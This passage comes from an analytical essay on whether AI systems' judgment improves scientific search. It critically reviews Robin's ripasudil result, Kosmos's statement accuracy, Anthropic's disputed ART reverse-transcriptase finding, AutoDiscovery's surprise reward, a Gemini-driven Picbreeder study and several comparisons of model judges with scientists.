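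Ghareeb and colleagues based the judge's instructions on comparisons that human experts had made. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what random selection would give. When the judge was given the same pair of drugs again, it chose the same one 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. These figures show that the judge can imitate expert preferences, but not that the drugs experts prefer work more often than the rest.

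The researchers tested Robin's top five candidates, one of which was a combination of two compounds. They treated a standard line of human retinal pigment cells, added beads that glow once a cell has taken them in, and measured the glow. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were available. They chose Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase, for further study. In a second round, they tested ten more of Robin's suggestions. The best was ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

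The size of ripasudil's effect depends on the analysis. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over control cells, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The comparison with Y-27632 was uneven because, according to the methods section, ripasudil was tested at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer treatment.

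Robin also proposed measuring how Y-27632 changes gene activity in the cells. The experiment showed a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. The researchers consider it a possible new drug target, though this is not yet confirmed. Proposing the experiment was arguably a better use of the system's judgment than the drug list, since it produced a lead that nobody had put into the search.

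The preprint claimed that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. That may be correct, but most of the reasoning had already been published. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had screened for substances that increase phagocytosis in the same cell type. Mao and Finnemann (2021), whom Ghareeb and colleagues cite, reported that blocking Rho kinase restores phagocytosis in pigment cells that lack an important receptor. Other researchers had suggested Rho kinase blockers for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina.

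Ripasudil had also been tested in the cell line that Robin's team later used. Gao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells*, found that it protected these cells against inflammatory damage. They named age-related macular degeneration among the diseases that such inflammation can cause and suggested that their results could help in treating eye disease. They did not study phagocytosis or single out the dry form. Robin's contribution was to connect ripasudil, phagocytosis and dry macular degeneration, which is a smaller step than finding a drug new to the field.

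Robin's developers accept part of this criticism. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, they conceded that the result was not a "move 37", a reference to a startling move AlphaGo played in 2016. Some people called the idea obvious in retrospect, and Andrew White, one of the developers, replied that it would still help patients in the end. Whether it will is still unknown. The treatments need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia.

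The preprint's abstract announced a novel treatment, while the abstract of the *Nature* version, published in May 2026 and quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), refers more cautiously to promising therapeutic candidates. The published version also has stronger evidence. Ghareeb (2026) reports in *Robin* that the work now includes validation in primary human retinal pigment cells, which come directly from human tissue and so resemble a patient's eye more closely than a cell line grown in laboratories for decades.

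### Kosmos, statement by statement

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a company that shares several researchers with FutureHouse. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and the system works in cycles of up to ten tasks, which either analyze data or search the literature. It stores summaries of the results in a shared record and uses that record, rather than a tournament, to decide what to do next. A run lasts up to 12 hours and ends with three or four reports. The model's judgment therefore affects which leads Kosmos follows and which findings it writes up, but the scientist's objective limits both.

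In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts did their own analysis or literature search for each statement, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on.

| Type of statement | Judged correct | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
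| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The counts follow from the percentages, because no other whole numbers fit them and add up to 102. With only 19 interpretations, the 57.9% could be off by about 20 points either way. Even so, Kosmos was least accurate when interpreting its results, the part of the work most like choosing a hypothesis. A correct statement can also be dull or already known, so none of these percentages is a rate of discovery.

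Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries, three that repeat earlier human findings and four that they present as new. For one of the repeats, Kosmos analyzed data from mice whose brains had been cooled to protect them from injury. It identified the same main change in metabolism as a study that was unpublished at the time, and nine of its top fifteen compounds were also in that study's top fifteen.

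In another repeat, Kosmos analyzed data from experiments on making perovskite solar cells, which are sensitive to the air in which they form. It reproduced the original researchers' finding that humidity during the heating step mattered most. It also found that a cell's current fell steadily as the amount of solvent vapor rose. The researchers had not reported this, and they then confirmed it independently. The result is modest, but nobody had asked Kosmos about that relationship.

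The heart study shows how much the instructions can contribute. Kosmos analyzed public genetic data and concluded that higher blood levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. Human researchers reached the same conclusion using the same method and data, with 31 of 32 significant proteins in common, but they had told Kosmos which software packages to use. Kosmos itself proposed a mechanism in which a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds, though current databases predict no such site at that position. Laboratory tests of the mechanisms it proposed were still under way when the paper appeared.

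Research groups that worked with the developers estimated that one full run did work that would have taken them about six months, and they rated its valuable findings as moderately to completely novel. These are collaborators' opinions, and the six-month estimate measures effort saved, which can be large even when a run finds nothing important.

### A yeast laboratory and OpenScientist

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have gone further in automating the experiments. In their brewer's yeast laboratory, an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments, interprets the results and revises its ideas, according to the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). The system runs on an updated version of Eve, a robot the group originally designed for drug discovery. The researchers gave the system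 information about the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*.

The system combines language models with automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions by logical rules. Wik does not specify which of the two selects the hypotheses, or how many hypotheses the system proposed, how many were removed by people and how many the laboratory tested. If the logical rules select the hypotheses, the search isn't guided by a model's judgment. This is a real possibility because Ross King, the study's senior author, built a robot called Adam that carried out experiments and generated new knowledge long before today's language models. King says that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities.

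OpenScientist, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026, investigates questions that scientists choose. A correct answer from it is therefore evidence of how well a system investigates a question, but not of how well it chooses one. Robin, by contrast, chose both the mechanism and the test once it had the name of a disease.

### The missing denominator

Before a drug succeeds in the laboratory, the model proposes candidates, the judge ranks them, and people choose which of them to test. To learn whether the judge helped, we need to know what happened at each step and how the candidates that dropped out would have done in the laboratory.

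| Case | Who set the goal | What the model offered | What people kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukemia | Researchers | A selection of existing drugs | 5 drugs | 3 of 5 inhibited cells |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Researchers | 3 targets | All 3 | Drugs for 2 of 3 reduced scarring |
| Co-Scientist, phage islands | Researchers who knew the answer | 5 hypotheses | All 5 | First choice matched the known answer |
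| Robin, first round | Researchers named the disease | 30 drugs | Top 5 | Y-27632 went on to further study |
| Robin, second round | The same researchers | A new set of drugs | 10 drugs | Ripasudil had the largest effect |
| Kosmos | Scientists, who also supplied data | 3 or 4 reports per run | 7 highlighted discoveries | 3 known findings, 4 presented as new |

Robin's first round has the clearest numbers. People followed the judge's ranking to choose 5 of 30 candidates to test, and left the other 25 untested. If 10 of the 30 would have increased phagocytosis, a random draw of five would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only 3 would have, the chance would still be 43%. Even with a useless judge, then, at least one success would be expected in the first case and unsurprising in the second.

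It is also not entirely clear how many compounds the team tried. Ghareeb and colleagues describe two rounds involving about 16 compounds, but their list of working concentrations has 21. The other five may have a simple explanation, but each extra compound tested raises the chance that the best one looks good by luck.

The same problem is larger in Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind says the system can explore thousands of research directions, while a laboratory tests a handful. Experiments on the hypotheses the tournament selected can't show how much its ranking helped. The ranking was valuable if most of the directions would have failed, but if many were reasonable variations on what specialists already believed, almost any ranking would have produced something that worked.

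A useful measure is the success rate among the judge's choices divided by the success rate among all candidates. A ratio of 1 means that the judge's choices did no better than a random draw, and a ratio of 3 means that they succeeded three times as often. Estimating the denominator requires testing some candidates that the judge ranked low, preferably in the same experiment and without telling the laboratory which are which. Reporting failures is necessary but doesn't replace this step. Anthropic's test of Claude's protein binders counted the failures, but nobody made the designs that Claude had discarded.

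Such a comparison needs more tests than any of these teams ran. Suppose a judge's choices work 30% of the time and random candidates 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a laboratory would need to test about 60 of each. This is affordable for drugs in a dish, since a standard plate for Robin's assay has 96 wells, although each drug needs several. It would be far more expensive in organoids that take weeks to grow, and few laboratories would pay for animal tests of candidates they expected to fail. Searches that test hypotheses on existing data, such as AutoDiscovery, can check the rejected ones much more cheaply.

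## The disputed enzyme finding of September 2026

The drug studies started from a disease to treat. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a search with a looser aim, in which about 950 Claude agents went through a huge protein database looking for unfamiliar systems built around one kind of enzyme. They found a pattern of repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had already found the pattern.

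### A known enzyme beside an unexplained array

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA. A reverse transcriptase does the opposite, making DNA from an RNA template. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend against phages. The enzyme's gene often sits beside a gene for a partner protein and a stretch of DNA that codes for RNA but not protein. A reverse transcriptase gene with unfamiliar neighbors may therefore belong to a system that nobody has described.

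Anthropic's find has three parts: a reverse transcriptase from jumbo phages (phages with unusually large genomes), a neighboring partner gene, and a long array of evenly spaced repeats. The company calls the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Each array codes for no protein and contains 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long.

The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind the best-known gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array alternates one repeated sequence with short, varied ones, many copied from viruses that attacked earlier. The cell copies the array into RNA and cuts the RNA into pieces, each of which guides a cutting protein to matching DNA. Scientists can choose where the protein cuts by supplying their own guide.

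Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that ART has an array similar to CRISPR's but none of the *cas* genes that make CRISPR's proteins. According to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. The shared features are a good reason to study ART, but they aren't evidence that it does any of those things.

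### How the agents arrived at it

The team gave Claude one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went.

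They recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read. ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noticed the repeats and wrote that it could see them "by eye". It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

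Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account, in which people only wrote the opening prompt and ran the laboratory tests afterwards, while the agents decided on their own which candidates deserved attention. By that account, the agents' judgment guided the search toward a goal that people had set, as in Co-Scientist. People made the final selection, because they decided what to do with the 19 reports.

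In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they wanted a search that used judgment. A standard program for mining sequence databases looks for relatives of a known system and sorts them by features its designers chose beforehand, so it misses any oddity outside those features. A human expert can spot such oddities, but the databases double in size every four years and experts can't look at everything.

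How autonomous the work was depends partly on what counts as direction. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the direction from its scientists as only "high-level", but they had picked an enzyme family that was already a productive place to look. Ilya Finkelstein, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. In his view, such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them. He could be right even if nobody intervened during the run, because experts can contribute their knowledge when they choose the brief and read the reports.

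The post also describes ART as a result from one of the group's first research programs, which implies there are others. One striking find would mean more if the group had run a single program than if it had run twenty.

### What the laboratory measured

Human scientists did all of the laboratory work, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes. They found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection.

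The 8% figure is the best evidence that the array has some function, because otherwise the phage would be putting a lot of its RNA into something useless. It also comes from published measurements, which Anthropic's agents and scientists could analyze but not influence. The figure doesn't show what the RNAs do.

| Claim about ART | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An array and a partner gene sit beside the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequence, which other biologists can inspect |
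| The array produces separate short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests and published phage data |
| The enzyme is active | Not yet shown |
| The enzyme works on those RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The system edits genes, or could be made to | Not yet shown |

Yoon and colleagues suggest that the distinct RNAs direct the enzyme. Biologists could test this by checking whether the purified enzyme makes DNA, whether that DNA matches the RNAs, and whether a phage without the array still infects bacteria normally.

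Work on another reverse transcriptase, DRT10, is much further along. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* identifies it as part of a bacterial defense against viruses and describes how it works with a neighboring RNA to make long stretches of repeated DNA. The RNA's sequence and shape determine how the enzyme adds each repeat. Nobody has published a comparable account for ART. The team posted its preprint on bioRxiv on October 11, without peer review. The version of Anthropic's announcement last modified on October 28 still describes ART's function as unknown.

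Outsiders can check that the pattern exists, and there is fair evidence that the phage uses it. But all six of the preprint's authors work at Anthropic, and no independent laboratory has yet reported repeating the experiments.

### Had someone already found it?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist, is well placed to recognize ART. *UG/Abi*, his paper with Gao and colleagues, described a large and varied family of bacterial reverse transcriptases linked to defense. He says his team had been studying the enzymes in Anthropic's announcement for four years.

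Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner protein. Mestre disputes that Claude was first. According to Recul, he told CNN that his unpublished doctoral work describes the same viral signatures, and called it "essentially the same finding".

If he is right, the agents' literature search could not have caught the problem, because his work was unpublished. Scientific credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, which favors Anthropic. But if another team had already found and studied the pattern, it was not a new discovery.

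In mid-October, nobody outside the dispute could yet compare the two bodies of work. Dated drafts and analysis files would settle most of the question if they described the array and the partner gene together, since years of work on the enzyme alone would not contradict Anthropic's claim. A third party such as the university could compare the work without publishing the dissertation early.

Mestre also questions how Claude found the pattern. He had used Claude extensively during his doctorate and kept drafts and analyses of these systems on a private account, and he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has decided to stop using Claude, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. He does not accuse the company of taking his work deliberately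 and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic's best evidence that Claude made the find independently is the record of the run. Yoon and colleagues report that, in the session transcripts, Claude examined the DNA directly and recognized the unusual repeats. They trace this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it credible that the agent saw the array in the sequence instead of recalling a description of it.

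The internal signals explain how Claude recognized the array but not why it was looking there, so they don't entirely rule out the suspected influence of training. A model that had learned something about these enzymes in training might be more inclined to open that stretch of DNA, and would then see the repeats just as the transcript records.

Anthropic could test this more directly by searching its training data for Mestre's conversations and letting an outside auditor confirm the result. It could also repeat the campaign with a model whose training data ended before he first discussed these systems with Claude. If that model also reported ART, the conversations would not be needed to explain the finding. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model may be less capable and one run can miss what another finds.

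### The easy part

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery" regardless of who came first. One wrote in a widely shared post that it is often easy to spot an odd group of genes and repeats, and that the real discovery is learning what it does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are preliminary and do not demonstrate gene editing or a mechanism.

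The history of CRISPR supports them. Researchers described its repeats in 1987, but an experiment showed that they were part of an immune system only twenty years later, and the editing tool came after that. Most of what people value about CRISPR came from that later work. But the later work had to start with somebody noticing the repeats, which is the comparison Anthropic draws in its post.

Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, led a more recent search that got past the first stage. His team mined sequence databases and sorted the results into groups using a protein language model, which is trained on protein sequences. One group stood out because its genes had regularly spaced repeats like those of CRISPR. The team found more than 20,000 of these proteins, mostly in phages. The repeats encode an RNA guide, according to the McGovern Institute at MIT. Anthropic has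 found the equivalent of the unusual group and the RNAs, but doesn't know whether ART's RNAs guide anything.

Zhang, also a co-author of *UG/Abi*, called the ART work "genuinely intriguing" and said it merited further investigation. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had changed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. He added that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

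The critics are right that ART has no demonstrated use, and a pattern with no known function is a small result. Still, if experts can spot such patterns easily but don't have time to look through billions of proteins, a system that searches the data and produces 19 reports is useful, as long as enough of the reports are good.

MIT Technology Review raised a different complaint, that AI companies present their systems as making discoveries themselves rather than as tools, like microscopes. That is mainly a dispute about credit. But unlike a microscope, the agents here did something close to choosing what to show the biologists, so it is fair to ask how well they chose.

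### What an independent match would be worth

Mestre's claim counts against ART's novelty, but it could also be evidence that Claude chose well. If he found the same array first and Claude learned nothing from him, then a specialist and a model independently picked it out from a very large number of possibilities. Mestre also went on studying these enzymes for years, which is a stronger sign of real interest than a rating on a form.

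Some arithmetic helps to show how strong this evidence would be. If the agents had chosen 19 of their 3,564 partner families at random, the chance of including one particular family would be

19 / 3,564 ≈ 0.5%

Mestre surveys these enzymes for a living and probably has notes on many odd systems, so the match is less impressive than it would be if he had named a single favorite in advance. If 50 of the 3,564 families were in his notes, the chance that a random 19 would include at least one of them rises to about 24%. ART also turned up on a side path, so the 3,564 families are only a rough guide to how many candidates the agents could have chosen from.

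The match became public because Mestre recognized his own subject among the 19 reports. A biologist with no interest in any of them would have had nothing to announce, so the public heard about one match and not about any misses. Co-Scientist's phage result was less prone to this selective reporting because the researchers knew the answer before they asked the question.

The match is evidence of Claude's judgment only if Claude found the pattern independently. If Claude had picked it up from Mestre's conversations, it would only have repeated his choice, and ART would not be new. If Mestre's drafts turn out to describe something different, ART may be new, but his years of work would support Claude's choice less directly.

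A blind comparison would avoid relying on one biologist's notes. Several specialists in reverse transcriptases could read the 19 reports mixed with reports on families that the agents had scored and passed over, all written in the same style. They could then say which ones they would spend a year on. Mestre could take part only if the organizers left out ART.

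## Whether the model's judgment raises the share of good results

A model judge helps a search if the results it keeps are better than those another selection signal would have kept. Researchers can test this by running the same search several times and changing only the signal. Few have done so, and more have compared a model's choices with experts' ratings or with what other researchers went on to publish. Many of these studies used models that have since been replaced, and a current model might choose better.

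### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

*AutoDiscovery*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, contains one of the few direct comparisons. The system starts with a dataset but no research question. GPT-4o proposes hypotheses, agents running on the same model test them, and the search follows up the results that surprised GPT-4o.

To measure surprise, the program asks GPT-4o n times whether the hypothesis is true, before the model has seen any evidence. After the analysis, it shows the model the result and asks n times again. It turns the answers into two Beta distributions. A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, and here it describes how likely the model thinks the hypothesis is. The average of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b), and the curve gets narrower as a and b grow. If k₁ of the earlier answers and k₂ of the later ones are "true", then

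belief before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

belief after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

Bayesian surprise measures how far the second curve has moved from the first:

surprise = ∫ p_after(θ) · ln[p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)] dθ

Suppose that n is 10 and that GPT-4o answers "true" 9 times before the analysis and once after it. Its belief moves from Beta(10, 2), with an average of 0.83, to Beta(11, 11), with an average of 0.5. For Beta distributions, the integral has an exact solution in terms of two standard functions, the beta function B and the digamma function ψ:

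surprise = ln[B(10, 2) / B(11, 11)] + 10ψ(11) − 10ψ(22) ≈ 10.47 + 23.52 − 30.68 ≈ 3.31 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The average ends at 0.5 because the formula weights the ten earlier and ten later answers equally, even though the model now outputs "true" only once in ten answers.

The search gives a result a reward of 1 if the average belief reaches or crosses 0.5 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the size of the surprise. The example above only just qualifies. If the model had answered "true" 6 times before and 4 times after, its belief would also have ended at Beta(11, 11), and the reward would have been the same, although the surprise would have been only 0.26 nats. If it had answered "true" all 10 times before and once after, the average would have stopped at 0.55 and the reward would have been 0. By these formulas, the reward is easiest to get on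 hypotheses for which the model's average belief starts near 0.5.

The program arranges the hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one grows out of the experiments on the branch above it. To decide where to grow the tree, it gives each hypothesis H a value:

value(H) = (surprises at or below H) / N(H) + C · √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

N is the number of visits, and C sets how strongly the search favors branches with few visits. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has 25 visits. A branch with 20 visits and 8 surprises has a value of 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97. A branch with 5 visits and 1 surprise has a value of 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33, so the program tries that one next. The program adds a new hypothesis below an existing one only when the existing one has few children for its number of visits.

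This search found between 5% and 29% more results that surprised GPT-4o than simpler searches did. The comparison covered 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioral science, with 500 hypotheses for each. All of the searches had the same reward, so the comparison shows that the tree is good at finding results that earn the reward. The developers separately tested whether the reward is a good one by replacing it.

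### Four ways to question the same model

They ran the tree search with four rewards, all from GPT-4o. One was Bayesian surprise. For the other three, they asked the model several times whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers as the reward. Three people with graduate training in science or engineering then rated each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets.

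| Reward that guided the search | Raters' surprise | Raters' interest | Raters' view of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Findings surprised people 67% of the time when Bayesian surprise guided the search, compared with 15% when the model's opinion of what was interesting guided it. The gap was about as large among raters who knew the subject well (62% against 14%). GPT-4o was the judge in every case, so the difference came from how the program questioned it. Asking the model directly whether something was surprising worked worst. Comparing its answers before and after an experiment worked far better, perhaps because the later answers depended on data that was new to the model.

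The other two columns weaken the case for any of the rewards. Raters found between 73% and 76% of the hypotheses interesting and between 78% and 80% useful, whichever reward had guided the search. Rewarding hypotheses that the model judged interesting did not raise the share that people found interesting. *AutoDiscovery* attributes this to the words being vague, since people disagree about what is interesting or useful. The raters may also have been generous and would have approved of about three-quarters of any reasonable list. Results from a search with random rewards would have helped to separate these explanations, but the raters saw none.

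Rewarding surprise is also risky, because mistakes are surprising too. Two people checked 175 of the experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully programmed, so coding errors explain few of the surprises. Chance could explain more. If a program tests 500 false hypotheses on one dataset at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 will look true. But in many of the surprises, the model expected an effect that the data did not support. Such a result may correct a common belief, or the dataset may have been too small to show the effect. Repeating the analysis on new data would help distinguish these explanations.

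Outsiders have since run AutoDiscovery's published code. *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) used it as one of four baselines on 40 data-analysis tasks, with Qwen3.5-plus in place of GPT-4o. The paper's new system, which keeps a written record of its open questions and how well the evidence supports each claim, did better than all four. Its share of claims that were both well supported and valuable was 6.25 percentage points higher than that of the closest baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the results, so this is weak confirmation for either system. The comparison also doesn't show that a scientist has learned something from AutoDiscovery that held up.

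### Picbreeder with a model in the visitors' place

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the picture-breeding website Picbreeder, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the pictures, and compared the results with a random baseline. They presented the paper, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation, in July 2026.

Each picture comes from a small neural network that calculates the color of every point from its position. In a session, the model starts from random pictures or from one in the shared archive. It looks at 15 variants and picks one or more as parents, and a program mutates these to make the next 15. After 20 generations, the model gives one picture a title and publishes it to the archive. The researchers ran each version six times, for 2,000 sessions per run. In the random version, a program made all the choices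 by chance.

To measure recognizable content, the researchers used a vision model to compare each archive's pictures with the names of 1,824 everyday things and recorded how closely the best picture matched each name. To measure visual variety, they picked 100 pictures that were as different from each other as possible and measured how far the rest of the archive spread around them. They did the same with one-sentence captions to measure variety of content. Higher scores are better in every column.

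| Who chose the pictures | Recognizable content | Visual variety | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The model's choices closed 78% of the gap between random and human choices in how recognizable the pictures were, but only 3% of the gap in the archive's visual variety. The difference in variety, 0.614 against 0.612, is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

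This seems to be because Gemini kept choosing the same kinds of pictures. On its own, it published dozens of nearly identical foxes and fishbones. When it could see its previous ten steps, it produced many soda cans viewed from above. It also bred from the same few pictures far more than people did. Making some of its selections random gave more varied pictures, but it still tended to choose the same families. The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* clustered in a similar way once they could see one another's scores.

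Earle and colleagues got the most variety by giving each session one of 1,000 invented personalities. That version produced more varied content than the human archive, but 10 to 20% of its pictures were dense patterns that nobody could interpret. The same model wrote the captions, and it may have described each of these patterns differently. The researchers still judged the human archive more diverse and more evocative by eye.

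Newer models do not always choose better. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it kept trying to perfect a few pictures. The smaller and open models that the researchers tried drifted toward noise.

The archive in a research system works in much the same way as an archive of pictures, although research results, unlike pictures, need to be true. If the judge strongly favors certain kinds of results, the search will keep producing polished variations on them, and many may pass a test of quality while adding little to one another.

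### A judge on top of a formula

When a search has an exact score, a model judge has a smaller role, and its contribution is easier to isolate. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve from Sakana AI, uses a judge only to avoid running near-duplicate programs. Before running a new program, it embeds the code and compares the embedding with those of stored programs. If the similarity is above 0.95, it can either reject the program outright or ask a language model whether the program is meaningfully different.

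*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) tested filtering by similarity, with and without the model's opinion, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. Filtering by similarity alone gave substantially better results than running everything. Adding the model's opinion improved them only marginally, and the researchers concluded that the similarity measure accounted for most of the improvement.

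This agrees with the appendix to *OMNI*, where a formula did as well as a judge when the duplicates were simple. But the test behind this result was narrow. The judge saw only programs that the formula had already flagged, and on a problem with an exact score, a dull but different program is soon eliminated anyway. A judge could matter more where nothing else removes dull candidates. The work dates from September 2025, so its models are more than a year old.

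### Where scientists and model judges disagree

Controlled searches of this kind are expensive in the laboratory sciences, so researchers there have mostly compared a model's ratings with those of specialists. The largest comparison is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and extracted the puzzle each one addressed, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Then they had 26 language models propose hypotheses and asked each preprint's authors to rate five of them. By June 2026 they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

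Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering, rated the same hypotheses on the same scales. None of their ratings for novelty, feasibility or the chance of being true had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. A correlation of 0.35 means the model's rating accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a fairly good rating, and the spread barely increased when Bao and colleagues encouraged them to use the extremes of the 9-point scale.

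The models were no better at picking the stronger of two ideas, which is often all a search requires. When one scientist had rated two hypotheses differently, o4-mini Deep Research picked the more novel one 43% of the time and the more feasible one 41% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. The model probably fell below that because it often gave both hypotheses almost the same rating. It did slightly better than guessing, at 55%, when picking the hypothesis more likely to be true.

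These figures look much worse than the agreement between models' and people's ratings of mathematics problems in *A Matter of Interest*. That study compared averages over many people, which smooths out individual taste, while Bao and colleagues compared each model with one specialist at a time. In their analysis of 26,731 submissions, conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, so no judge can be expected to score close to 100%.

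Bao and colleagues got better results than with their first judges by training a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. On pairs it had not seen, the biology version picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time, the more feasible one 62% and the more probable one 67%. The untrained judges' poor results therefore don't mean that language models can't learn scientific taste. A developer who wants a judge with a biologist's taste could train a model on biologists' choices instead of writing a prompt.

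Biologists' preferences may still be the wrong thing for a model to copy. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and a hypothesis's chance of being true affected their willingness more than twice as much as its novelty did. A model that copied these preferences would steer a search toward safe and familiar ideas. No one tested the hypotheses, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the scientists or the models were better at picking the true ones.

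The results also depend on what the model proposes, because even a perfect judge can't keep an idea that was never proposed. People don't often suggest that two things are unrelated, and all 26 models did so even less often.

### Ratings against later research

The published record offers a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion at the time. In March 2026, Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had Llama 3.3 70B generate 200 research ideas about machine learning. The model had learned nothing from after December 2023, and half of the ideas came with access to papers from before June 2023. Jiang compared all 200 with 27,589 papers that appeared between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea that closely matched at least one of them got the score of its best match, which combined citations with publication at a leading conference:

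score = 0.6 × (citations, scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × (1 if at a leading conference, otherwise 0)

Each idea got a score for later impact, which was 0 if the idea matched nothing. Ideas that the model had written with access to earlier papers averaged 0.297, and the others averaged 0.119. Qwen3-32B, acting as the judge, rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10 overall. Among the ideas written with access to papers, its ratings of novelty and predicted impact correlated negatively with later impact (−0.29 and −0.22). Only its feasibility ratings correlated positively (+0.25).

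The test itself partly explains the negative figure for novelty. A truly new idea is less likely to resemble anything that appears in the next 30 months, so it will tend to score 0 however good it is. The figure for predicted impact is harder to dismiss. Jiang found that the judge favored grand but vague proposals, such as "unified frameworks", and undervalued specific technical ones. It gave a below-median rating to one modest-sounding idea for making image generators more efficient, which closely matched a paper that other researchers later cited. A search that followed this judge would have moved toward proposals that sound important. Both models are now old, and the matching relies on embeddings, which can match an idea to a paper that shares only its topic.

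### Novelty checks that reject good ideas

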